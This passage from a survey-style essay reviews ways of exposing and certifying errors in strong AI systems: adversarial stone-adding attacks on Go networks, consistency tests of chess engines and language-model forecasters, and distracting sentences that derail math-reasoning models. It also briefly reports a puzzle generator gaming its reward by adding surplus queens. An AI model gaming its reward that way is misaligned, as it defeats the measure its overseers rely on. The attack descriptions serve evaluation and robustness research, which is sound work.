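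KataGo, the strongest player, was also the hardest to trick into a bad move. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of examiner, because an examiner that shares KataGo's blind spots can't detect errors that both make but can still detect errors by the other three programs. This effect can't have been large for value attacks, since they succeeded against KataGo in nearly every game.

The type of game also mattered. Averaged over the four networks, a single stone produced a bad move with a loss of 0.7 in 51% of the games between AlphaGo Master and human champions, compared with 84% of those between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Lan and colleagues suspected that lopsided games leave fewer chances for an attack, because the winner is obvious and a player far ahead can make a poor move and still win. They tested this with new games between full-strength KataGo and a smaller version.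 When the smaller version had 5 simulations, one-stone attacks on KataGo's policy failed in all 20 games. Success rates rose as the smaller version received more simulations.

They then gave the target a search. This experiment covered only KataGo, only the 19 AlphaGo Zero games, and only errors of at least 0.5:

| Target's simulations | Value attack, one / up to two stones | Policy attack, one / up to two stones |
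|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100 / 100 | 84 / 100 |
| 5 | 89 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| 10 | 89 / 95 | 95 / 100 |
| 25 | 84 / 89 | 79 / 100 |
| 50 | 53 / 58 | 21 / 68 |

A very short search gave no protection against bad moves. At 5 simulations, one-stone policy attacks worked in all 19 games, three more than with no search. Protection appeared at 25 simulations and was much stronger at 50, where these attacks worked in only 4 games.

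Lan and colleagues state in their abstract that two added stones made KataGo at 50 simulations play a losing move in 58% of these games. In the table, 58% is the rate for value attacks and the rate for bad moves is 68%, so the abstract understates how often KataGo played a losing move. The difference is only two games out of 19, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from roughly 46% to 85%. Both rates are based on the examiner's judgments, before any human had looked at the examples.

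### Targets that search as long as the examiner

The method needs an examiner that judges better than the target. KataGo with 50 simulations is well below an examiner with 800. Lan and colleagues say that the hint should let them attack a target as strong as the examiner, but their results by search length stop at 50 simulations, and one published example used 100. They argue that KataGo is already superhuman at 50. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but nobody has reported trying this attack at that level.

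Lengthening the examiner's search would bring diminishing returns. On the chess puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, increasing the search from 32 positions to 800 raised the share of correct moves by 19.5 percentage points, but increasing it from 800 to 2,048 added only 1.3. An examiner searching 2,048 positions would therefore find few errors in a target searching 800, unless the examiner also had a hint.

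Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a program to compose puzzles whose solutions look wrong at first. They rewarded the program for positions where a shallow engine search disagreed with a deep one, which they treated as more accurate. The share of generated positions that met their standard for counter-intuitiveness rose from 0.22% to 2.5%. The puzzles have no original position to compare against, so they resemble the known blind spots of Go programs more than adversarial examples. Training also exposed weaknesses in the automatic score. The program learned to raise its reward by adding surplus pieces, such as a second white queen, until Feng and colleagues ruled such boards out.

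Joshi builds the comparison into the search. His program fixes its model of the opponent's replies after a few simulations, then keeps searching its own moves at full length. It therefore favors positions that the opponent, a copy of the program, misjudges on a short search. He suggests that training on such games could make programs harder to attack, but he had not yet trained one this way.

Language models have no game tree to search, but they can repeat a check many times. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model for writing and checking proofs, generates several independent analyses of each proof and then checks whether the reported flaws are real. If one analysis finds a flaw with probability $p$, then $n$ independent ones find it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 83% for $p = 0.2$ and $n = 8$. If the model can't recognise the flaw at all, $p$ is zero and repetition doesn't help.

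A search that uses no learned judgment avoids that problem. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) proposes a planner that tries sequences of actions and observes where they lead, without consulting the model of the agent under test. If the agent fails a task and the planner finds a way to complete it, the plan proves that the task was possible. A depth-limited planner may miss a solution that exists, so its failure is much weaker evidence that the task was impossible. In Go, no such search can follow every line from the middle of a game to its end, so the examiner has to rely on a network's estimates.

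## How the strength of the verifier sets the difficulty

Even when an altered position satisfies the examiner, a verifier must be able to certify it. Lan and colleagues claim that adversarial examples become harder to find as the verifier becomes weaker. They give no proof, but a short calculation supports the claim.

Let $p$ be the share of altered positions in which the target makes an error, and let $q$ be the share of those errors that the verifier can certify. An attacker who tries altered positions at random succeeds with probability $pq$ on each one, so he needs $1/(pq)$ positions on average to find the first certified example. Suppose the target errs in 1 position out of 1,000. With a verifier that can certify 70% of the errors, the attacker needs about 1,430 positions on average. Against the same target, with a verifier that can certify only 5%, he needs 20,000.

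The errors that a verifier can certify are a subset of the target's errors. A weaker player's subset doesn't always lie entirely inside a stronger player's, so an amateur may be able to certify some errors that a professional can't. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared millions of human moves in chess endgames with exact solutions and found that stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in some positions. The calculation still holds, because it only requires the weaker verifier to certify a smaller share of errors overall.

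Anderson and colleagues also found that a position's difficulty predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or remaining time did. By the same reasoning, $q$ may depend more on the kind of errors a target makes than on which amateur judges them.

### When the verifier guesses

The calculation assumes that the verifier abstains when he is unsure. If he guesses, apparent successes become easier to find. Suppose the judge who can certify 5% of errors also condemns 10% of the target's correct moves. Out of 100,000 positions, 100 contain errors, and he certifies 5 of them. He also condemns 9,990 of the 99,900 correct moves. The attacker gets about one apparent success for every ten positions, but only about 1 in 2,000 of these is real. Even if the judge condemned only 1% of the correct moves, he would produce about 200 false examples for every real one.

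In Lan and colleagues' method, the examiner removes most correct moves before a human verifier sees anything, so false examples would be much rarer. But the verifier is there to catch the examiner's mistakes, and one who guesses can't do that.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives an example of a verifier too weak for the answers it checked. One language model answered questions from a very hard academic test, and a second challenged its answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Haiku 4.5 checked, the answers that the procedure marked as reliable were correct 15.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the rest. The paper attributes this to Haiku challenging answers on subjects it dimly recognised and accepting those it could not evaluate at all. On another test, with the same model answering throughout, replacing a small checker with a much larger one increased the marked answers'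 advantage from 6.6 to 17.3 percentage points.

A weak verifier can avoid guessing on hard cases if a stronger verifier is available to check them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a weak verifier scores each answer and, depending on the score, accepts it, rejects it or passes it to a stronger, more resource-intensive verifier. Reducing the weak verifier's errors usually requires the strong one to check more answers.

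The paper also points out that honest scores can be useless. If 1 position in 1,000 contains an error, a judge who gives every position a 0.1% chance of containing one is right on average, but the scores don't help anyone find the errors.

### The cost of meeting a human standard

Lan and colleagues allow for the verifier's weakness by adding restrictions, such as the rule that added stones must lie in settled territory. Comparing the attack with and without this rule gives a rough idea of what it costs to produce examples that people can check. The table shows the percentage of games in which KataGo's network, without search, made a bad move that lost at least 70 percentage points. The first number in each pair is for one added stone and the second for up to two:

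| Games | With the territory rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero against itself | 68 / 89 | 80 / 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | 85 / 100 | 95 / 100 |
| LG Cup finals | 45 / 80 | 60 / 100 |
| Asian TV Cup finals | 50 / 85 | 75 / 100 |

Consistent with the claim, the rule made bad moves harder to find, but two-stone value attacks succeeded equally often with or without the rule.

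Without the rule, the policy attacks also called the examiner about two to seven times as often. Lan and colleagues suspect that stones outside settled territory are more likely to change the meaning of a position, which would make more candidates invalid. Nobody showed the extra examples to amateurs, so some may have been just as easy to certify.

Research on text attacks had already found a much larger drop. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs that fool text classifiers by replacing words with supposed synonyms. Ten paid online workers rated each example from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"), but the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film, and "ride"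 with "motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then tightened the constraints on TextFooler, the better of the two programs. They raised the minimum similarity it required for words and sentences until people generally agreed that the meaning was preserved, and they added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from between 85% and 95%, depending on the dataset, to between 5% and 15%. Removing the stricter limit on words brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. Most of the lost successes had depended on words that people would not accept as synonyms.

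This drop is a better example of the danger of guessing than of the effect of a weak verifier. TextFooler's original limits let through many invalid examples, which made its success rate look high. The people who replaced those limits weren't weak judges, since ordinary readers are the authority on what an English sentence means. The stricter limits probably excluded some valid examples too, because they relied on high similarity scores instead of a reader's judgment of each sentence.

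Even readers did not agree closely with one another. On average, about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five ratings. The wording of the question also affected the ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high scores when the sentences share many words, even if the meanings differ.

Two later papers support their doubts about automatic attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers gave altered texts an average of only 2.11 out of 4 for preserving the original meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to write the attacks. These writers fooled the classifier in 49% of attempts when they had to keep the text natural and its sentiment unchanged. Other readers judged that 58% of the successful changes had kept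 the sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones. In some of the apparent errors, therefore, the sentiment had changed and the classifier's new label was correct.

### What three amateurs could certify

Lan and colleagues also tested 100 of their Go examples, drawn at random from all their experiments, on three amateurs ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as a player improves, and dan ranks then count up from 1. Each rank is worth roughly one free move at the start of a game, so the weakest of the three would need about six for an even game against the strongest.

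First, the three amateurs saw each original board and the stones that the attack had added. After a short look, they certified the added stones as meaningless in 90% of the examples. They certified the other 10% after thinking longer and discussing them, so a verifier's effective strength depends on time and discussion as well as rank.

Amateurs quickly certified 90 of the 100 examples that Lan and colleagues tested. Because the sample was small, the share among all examples of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94% (the 95% confidence interval).

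In the second part of the study, which covered policy attacks, the amateurs saw the board before and after the alteration, along with the target's move on each. Anderson and colleagues' chess data suggest why this hint helps. In positions where only one move preserved the result, players went wrong more often as the number of available moves increased.

With this hint, the amateurs recognised the bad move in every example where the target was a network without search, and in 70% of the examples where the target used search. Lan and colleagues don't report how many examples were in each group, so the uncertainty is hard to calculate. If the second group had 20 examples, for instance, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 85%.

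The paper's abstract describes these results differently. It says that 90% of the examples led the program to play "an obviously inferior action", but in the body the 90% refers to the added stones. Both statements could be true if two-thirds of the bad moves came from networks without search, since the weighted average of 100% and 70% would then be 90%. The abstract also describes the mistakes as obvious even to beginners, but none of the three judges was a beginner. Beginners start at around 30 kyu, far below a 2 kyu player.

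Lan and colleagues don't mention using any correct moves as a control. A judge who called every move wrong would have scored 100% in the second part of the study, so the results can't show how often these amateurs would accept a false example. The amateurs probably weren't calling every move wrong, since they called only 70% of the searching programs' moves wrong.

The study also doesn't test the claim about the verifier's strength. Lan and colleagues give one result for all three amateurs together, so readers can't tell whether the 2-kyu player certified fewer examples than the 5-dan player. In the related game of NoGo, a weaker program did the checking, but they didn't vary its strength.

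### Why stronger targets make subtler errors

Lan and colleagues say the drop from 100% to 70% occurs because the searching programs can look ahead. If a move loses a large group within two or three turns, even a short search is likely to find the capture and reject the move. The remaining errors tend to be punished later, or only by a reply that the search hardly tried. An amateur has to follow the same long sequence of moves to see what is wrong.

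In one of the published examples, the target, a program using 100 simulations, was playing White and needed to save a large group. After the attack added two stones, the program played elsewhere, and the group could no longer survive. Even with the right move marked on the board, people found it hard to confirm that White's actual move was a mistake, because they would have had to work out how Black captures the group against White's best defence.

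Search makes the attack harder because it reduces both the number of errors and the share of them that people can certify. Suppose that a network errs in 1 altered position out of 1,000 and an amateur can certify every error. The attacker must try 1,000 positions on average to find a certifiable error. If search removes four-fifths of the errors and the amateur can certify 70% of the rest, the attacker must try about 7,140.

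Success rates based on the examiner's judgment are too high if a human has to verify the examples. The attack made KataGo at 50 simulations play bad moves in 68% of games. If amateurs could certify 70% of those examples, the rate would fall to about 48%. The true figure might be higher, because the attack stopped at its first success in each game and could have kept searching for an example that was easier to check.

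Language models show a similar pattern. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared GPT-4o with a much smaller model as verifiers of other models' answers. As the answering models became stronger, both verifiers caught a smaller share of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller model shrank.

But an amateur can easily see some errors that a long search doesn't fix. KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups is the best-known case. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new attacker against a May 2024 version of KataGo that had already been trained on such positions. The attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. A human in KataGo's place could simply capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring, because the stones inside have few empty points next to them and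 no way to escape.

### Errors that no available judge can certify

Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human robust" if opponents can't make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. In the full definition, an all-knowing observer watches the program play and may ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of the program's decisions. The program fails if the observer can find moments when the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better.

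The definition can use verifiers of different strengths. Tseng and colleagues borrow the idea of a person of ordinary skill from patent law, and also suggest versions for amateurs, professionals and world champions. A stronger human could improve on more of the program's decisions, so the standard becomes harder to meet.

The human gets less help here than in Lan and colleagues' study. The observer chooses the moment but doesn't reveal the right move, so the human has to find it himself. In Lan and colleagues' main example, he would have to find E1 on his own instead of comparing it with E11. The request is still a small hint that something important is at stake.

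Requiring the person to act intentionally excludes lucky habits. Some beginners rush to capture stones that their opponent can no longer save. This wastes moves, but it may happen to stop an attacker from using those stones later. The protection would disappear as soon as the beginners learned that the captures were unnecessary.

None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested met even the weakest version of their standard. They say that an amateur can choose the right defence against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time". They base this on how simple the defences are, and don't report a count of amateurs' attempts. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that their original attacker loses to amateur players, which supports the claim.

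A program could meet the standard and still make many errors. If it loses to a much stronger program, and no human could have saved the game, the loss doesn't count against it. Small mistakes don't count either unless they change the winner, although Tseng and colleagues suggest a stricter version that also counts mistakes that lose more than five points. The standard also applies only to a chosen set of opponents. A program might pass against all of them and still play E11 on Lan and colleagues' altered board, because none of them could make it waste the move that the alteration requires.

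Tseng and colleagues therefore add two measures that don't depend on human judgment of the moves. One is how much computing it takes to train an attacker that beats the program. The other is how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve when the program searches longer. Both can reveal a weakness without anyone identifying the bad move, but they can't replace a certificate for a particular error.

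A professional could certify some of the errors that Go programs make in brilliant-move puzzles, even though an amateur can't. No human could certify errors whose refutations are too long or intricate for any professional.

Failing to find examples reveals little about errors the verifier can't certify. Suppose an attacker tries 60,000 random positions and the verifier certifies no errors. With 95% confidence, certifiable errors occur in fewer than about 1 position in 20,000. If the verifier can certify 5% of the target's errors, the target errs in fewer than about 1 position in 1,000. But if the verifier can't certify any of them, the attacker would get the same result even if the target erred in every position. Finding out what share the verifier can certify requires testing it on errors established by other means.

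## Checking by consistency between answers

An examiner has to be more accurate than the target, so Lan and colleagues' method stops working when the target is the best program available. Fluri and colleagues avoid this requirement by asking the target several related questions and comparing its answers. If the answers can't all be right, the target has made a mistake, even when nobody knows the right answer to any of the questions.

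Suppose a forecasting program gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A person who doesn't know the right chances can still tell that at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage.

A *consistency rule* pairs a relation $P$ between inputs with a relation $Q$ between answers. Whenever the inputs satisfy $P$, the right answers must satisfy $Q$, whatever those answers are. A program obeys the rule if its own answers satisfy $Q$ whenever the inputs satisfy $P$.

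In the example, $P$ holds because the first event can't happen without the second, and $Q$ requires the first event's probability to be no higher than the second's. The verifier must be able to check $P$ and $Q$, but he doesn't have to answer the questions.

A violation proves less than a good examiner could. Suppose two positions must have the same right answer $y$, and the target gives them the values $a$ and $b$. Since

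$$|a - b| \le |a - y| + |b - y|,$$

at least one of the two values is wrong by at least half the gap between them. If the target gives two equivalent positions win rates of 0.8 and 0.3, one of these is wrong by at least 0.25, but the verifier can't tell which. To guarantee an error of 0.5, the smallest that Lan and colleagues counted, the two win rates would have to be 0 and 1.

The value attack in Go resembles a consistency check, but it relies on the examiner's estimate that the two positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues prefer equivalences that follow from the rules of a game or the laws of probability.

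Software testers call this approach *metamorphic testing*, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues described in a 1998 technical report. *Metamorphic Testing*, by Segura, Towey and colleagues, presents it as a way to test programs that seem untestable. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 2 to ten decimal places, but knows that $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$. If a program gives different results for the two sides, it has a bug.

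A check is *sound* if it flags only real errors, and *complete* if it flags all of them. Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules that always hold, so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that these rules would miss many errors. One violation shows that a program is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent would require covering every possible input, which is rarely feasible.

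### Four rules for chess

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with four rules that an amateur can understand. Three of them are exact:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win.
- **Board symmetry.** Apart from pawns, chess pieces move the same way in every direction. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle (a special joint move of king and rook), its value stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected.
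- **Swapped sides.** If White and Black exchange their entire setups, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same chances as before.

The fourth rule is approximate. Leela's evaluation should stay about the same after it plays the move it recommends, because the evaluation is supposed to assume best play by both sides. But a program's evaluations usually become more certain as the game goes on, so Fluri and colleagues expect a small change at each turn, on the order of $1/N$ when $N$ turns remain. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If one side goes on to win from an evaluation of 0.4 over the next 40 turns, the evaluation has to rise by 0.6 in total, or 0.015 per turn on average.

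Small violations of the exact rules don't mean much either. With perfect play, a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an evaluation of 0.3 expresses uncertainty and can't be exactly right. If Leela gives 0.30 for a board and 0.36 for its mirror image, the difference is an error, but one too small to lose a game.

### How often Leela broke the rules

Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The board-symmetry test used 200,000 randomly generated boards with eight pieces each. The other tests used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

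| Rule | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

A difference of 1.0 is the gap between a certain win and a draw. Differences above 0.5 were rare, occurring on 0.09% of 200,000 boards, or about 180. In one published example, turning or reflecting the board changed the system's estimate of the winning chances of the player to move by 69 percentage points. An amateur can certify that error by checking that one board is a rotation or reflection of the other.

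The rows aren't directly comparable. For board symmetry, Fluri and colleagues applied seven rotations and reflections to each board and recorded the largest difference, so each board had several chances to fail.

Leela did best on swapped sides, but its network's design may explain that result. AlphaZero-type networks usually receive the board from the perspective of the player to move. Swapping the sides then gives the network almost the same input, so it returns almost the same answer, whether right or wrong.

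Random testing finds rare errors inefficiently, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. It began with 1,000 random boards and selected those whose evaluations by Leela changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then exchanged pieces between pairs of these boards, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. It restarted with new boards until it had tried 50,000.

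With Leela searching 1,600 positions, 0.09% of the algorithm's boards produced differences above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random boards, which Fluri and colleagues report as a ninefold improvement. That multiple is imprecise because it compares roughly 45 boards with 5, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Boards bred from one another may also share a single underlying error. The algorithm found fewer differences above 0.05 than random testing did (8.9% of boards compared with 15.0%).

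### Whether a longer search removes the violations

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move test with searches of different lengths:

| Positions searched | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

When the search grew from 400 to 3,200 positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. On average, each doubling of the search removed 31% to 47% of the remaining failures.

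Stockfish, which searches differently from Leela, also broke all four rules. Fluri and colleagues compared a version that evaluates positions with a neural network to an older version that uses a formula written by human experts. They adjusted the length of each search until both versions played about as well as Leela. The network version needed 81,000 positions per search, and the older version needed 4.1 million.

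Although the two versions were equally strong, the older one was more consistent. When the sides were swapped, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 1.4% of positions, compared with 4.7% for the network version. When it searched only 81,000 positions, it lost this advantage, and its failure rate on board symmetry rose from 1.2% to 12.4%. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the length of the search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

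Two other groups disagree about what such violations reveal about Stockfish. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions with rules that included board symmetry and swapped colours, and found non-negligible deviations for every rule. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), a replication by Martin and colleagues, confirmed these results under the original conditions but questioned those conditions. The original positions included random boards, endgames and checkmate problems, and Stockfish had searched only 10 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player).

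Martin and colleagues then used deeper searches, positions from real games and other versions of Stockfish. According to Hu and colleagues, Martin's team found the engine much more consistent, and reports that each position has a search depth beyond which the differences disappear.

The two sets of results are compatible. A large violation at 10 plies shows that Stockfish misjudged at least one position at that depth, but it is weak evidence about the engine people actually use, which searches much deeper. This objection applies less to the Leela results, because Leela was already superhuman at the setting tested and most of the positions came from real games. But Leela's large failures on recommended moves had almost disappeared by the time it searched 1,600 positions.

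### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models as forecasters, because nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. In 2023 they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 questions in 1,220 variants. One rule required the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another required differently worded versions of a question to get the same answer. A third covered quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100 metres world record, which can't get slower.

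The last rule concerned pairs of events. If $\Pr(A \mid B)$ is the chance of $A$ given that $B$ happens, then

$$\Pr(A \mid B)\,\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\,\Pr(A),$$

because both sides equal the chance that both events happen. This is a form of Bayes' rule.

Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The table shows how often strong violations occurred:

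| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models often give different answers to the same question, which could produce violations by chance, so Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times. This random variation explained less than 20% of the strong violations of the wording rule.

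In a separate test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects drawn from real criminal records, and for ten altered versions of each suspect with a better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail for the original record but approved it for a worse one. The rule that a worse record shouldn't help a suspect is a principle of fairness rather than a law of logic, but few people would defend a judge who broke it. The model was more consistent here than in forecasting, probably because each case had only a few facts to weigh. A simple policy can pass this test and still be legally wrong in many cases.

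A targeted search also helped in law. Fluri and colleagues tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" decisions.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forecaster's violations of ten consistency rules predict its accuracy. They measured violations in terms of betting. Suppose a program gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one of them can win, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. For each party, a gambler can sell the program a bet that pays \$1 if that party wins, at 60 cents a bet. He collects \$1.20 and pays out at most \$1, so he makes at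 least 20 cents whoever wins.

Paleka and colleagues use a more realistic market in which the odds shift as the gambler bets. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $q$, his guaranteed profit is

$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failing the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but give a profit of about 0.057. This counts as a larger error because a mistake about a nearly certain or nearly impossible event can have worse consequences.

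OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, often failed on questions taken from forecasting websites. It exceeded the threshold in 58% of checks on an event and its opposite, and in 56% of checks on different wordings of the same question.

Paleka and colleagues then compared violations with accuracy, using questions whose outcomes they knew but which the models had not seen in training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a program that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between violations, measured by the gambler's profit, and the Brier score. A value near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

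| Rule | Forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Different wording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability rule requires the chance of $A$ times the chance of $B$ given $A$ to equal the chance of both. Consistency with this rule tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, but consistency with some simpler rules barely tracked it on the news questions. General ability probably explains part of the overall correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score on the two sets, not far below the figures for all ten rules together. An alternative measure of violations, based on statistical testing, had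 higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

As Paleka and colleagues point out, a program that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and different wording. It satisfies seven of their ten rules, but it fails the conditional-probability rule because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5. A rule that this program fails has a better chance of separating good forecasters from cautious ones.

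Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o mini for several related forecasts and adjusts them towards agreement. Its answers became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent under other rules. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of consistency between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the answers became no more consistent across different wordings or with Bayes' rule. Training a model to satisfy a consistency rule therefore makes that rule less useful as a test.

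These rules also assume that the forecasts don't influence events. If a government asks a model how likely a bank is to fail and acts on the answer, a high forecast may lead to a rescue that prevents the failure. The right answer then depends on the model's answer. Fluri and colleagues say that their method can't handle such cases without changes.

### Language models at the chessboard

Hu and colleagues applied chess rules to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were current in late 2025. Each model evaluated 500 pairs of pawnless positions in which the second board was the first rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within 300 centipawns (the value of three pawns) of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated board illegal.

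In 223 of the pairs, the two boards weren't exactly equivalent, because a player could still castle later on the original board but not on the turned one. Hu and colleagues kept such a pair only if Stockfish's evaluations of the two boards differed by at most 80 centipawns, so for these pairs the check relied on a stronger program. The other 277 pairs were exactly equivalent. Even if all 53 pairs that the best model passed were among those 277, it would have failed to give matching scores for the other 224, or 81%.

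The study also shows that an average can hide failures. When a model refused to evaluate a board or called it illegal, the average left out that pair because there was no difference to measure. Depending on the model, the average for turned boards covered only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs. A model that rejected every difficult board could therefore look very consistent. Hu and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of consistent pairs.

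On four other tests, including mirrored boards and swapped colours, the models ranked almost the same by consistency as by accuracy against Stockfish. The rankings differed only in the top two places, where GPT-5.1 was the most consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem shouldn't change the answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that do change a model's answer. One problem asked for the chance of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads, which is 7/128. When they appended a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, the language model DeepSeek V3 answered 7/32.

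Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that DeepSeek V3 got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, another language model proposed additions to the text for up to 20 rounds, and DeepSeek V3 answered 574 of the altered problems incorrectly. The researchers then gave these 574 to DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step, and it got about 114 wrong.

People checked the 114 altered problems that had apparently fooled R1 and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. The attacking model had instructions to preserve the meaning and to criticise its own changes, but it often added numbers that changed the problem. R1's answer differed from the human solution in about 80% of the problems that kept their meaning. By these figures, only about 55 of the 114 apparent errors (48%) were real errors on fair problems. An automatic check that assumed every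 addition was harmless would have been wrong about the rest.

Rajeev and colleagues then chose three sentences that don't depend on the problem and tested them on 225 new problems. At least one sentence led R1 to a wrong answer on 4.5% of these problems, compared with a normal error rate of 1.5%. They describe this as a threefold increase, but the comparison may be unfair because R1 had three chances to fail on each problem. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt and errors are independent, R1 would make at least one error in three attempts 4.4% of the time without any attack.

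The results for single sentences avoid this problem. Adding advice about saving money multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the rate doubled with a question about whether the answer might be around 175. Rajeev and colleagues say in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but their results list a factor of 1.0 for R1, meaning no increase, and 1.24 for a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

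The question about 175 produced an error that a patient reader can certify. In a geometry problem, R1 first found that side $BC$ of a triangle had length 61. After the researchers added the question, it ran into contradictions and settled on 175, because the problem had suggested that number. A standard theorem gives $BC \times CX = 97^2 - 86^2 = 2013$, where $CX$ has to be a whole number. Since 2013 is 33 times 61 but isn't divisible by 175, the second answer is wrong. The consistency rule alone shows only that the two answers can't both be right.

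### Answers that ought to change

A rule can also require the answer to change. The classifier broke such a rule on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits by keeping its old label after the digit had become a different one. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) applied the same idea to biology in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*.

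A protein is a chain of units called residues, folded into a particular shape. Many medicines are *ligands*, molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Masters and colleagues changed every residue that touched the ligand and checked whether the models predicted a new position for the ligand.

They changed the residues in three separate ways. The first was to replace them with glycine, the smallest residue, which removes most of what holds the ligand in place. The second was to replace them with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and push the ligand out. The third was to replace each residue with one that had very different properties.

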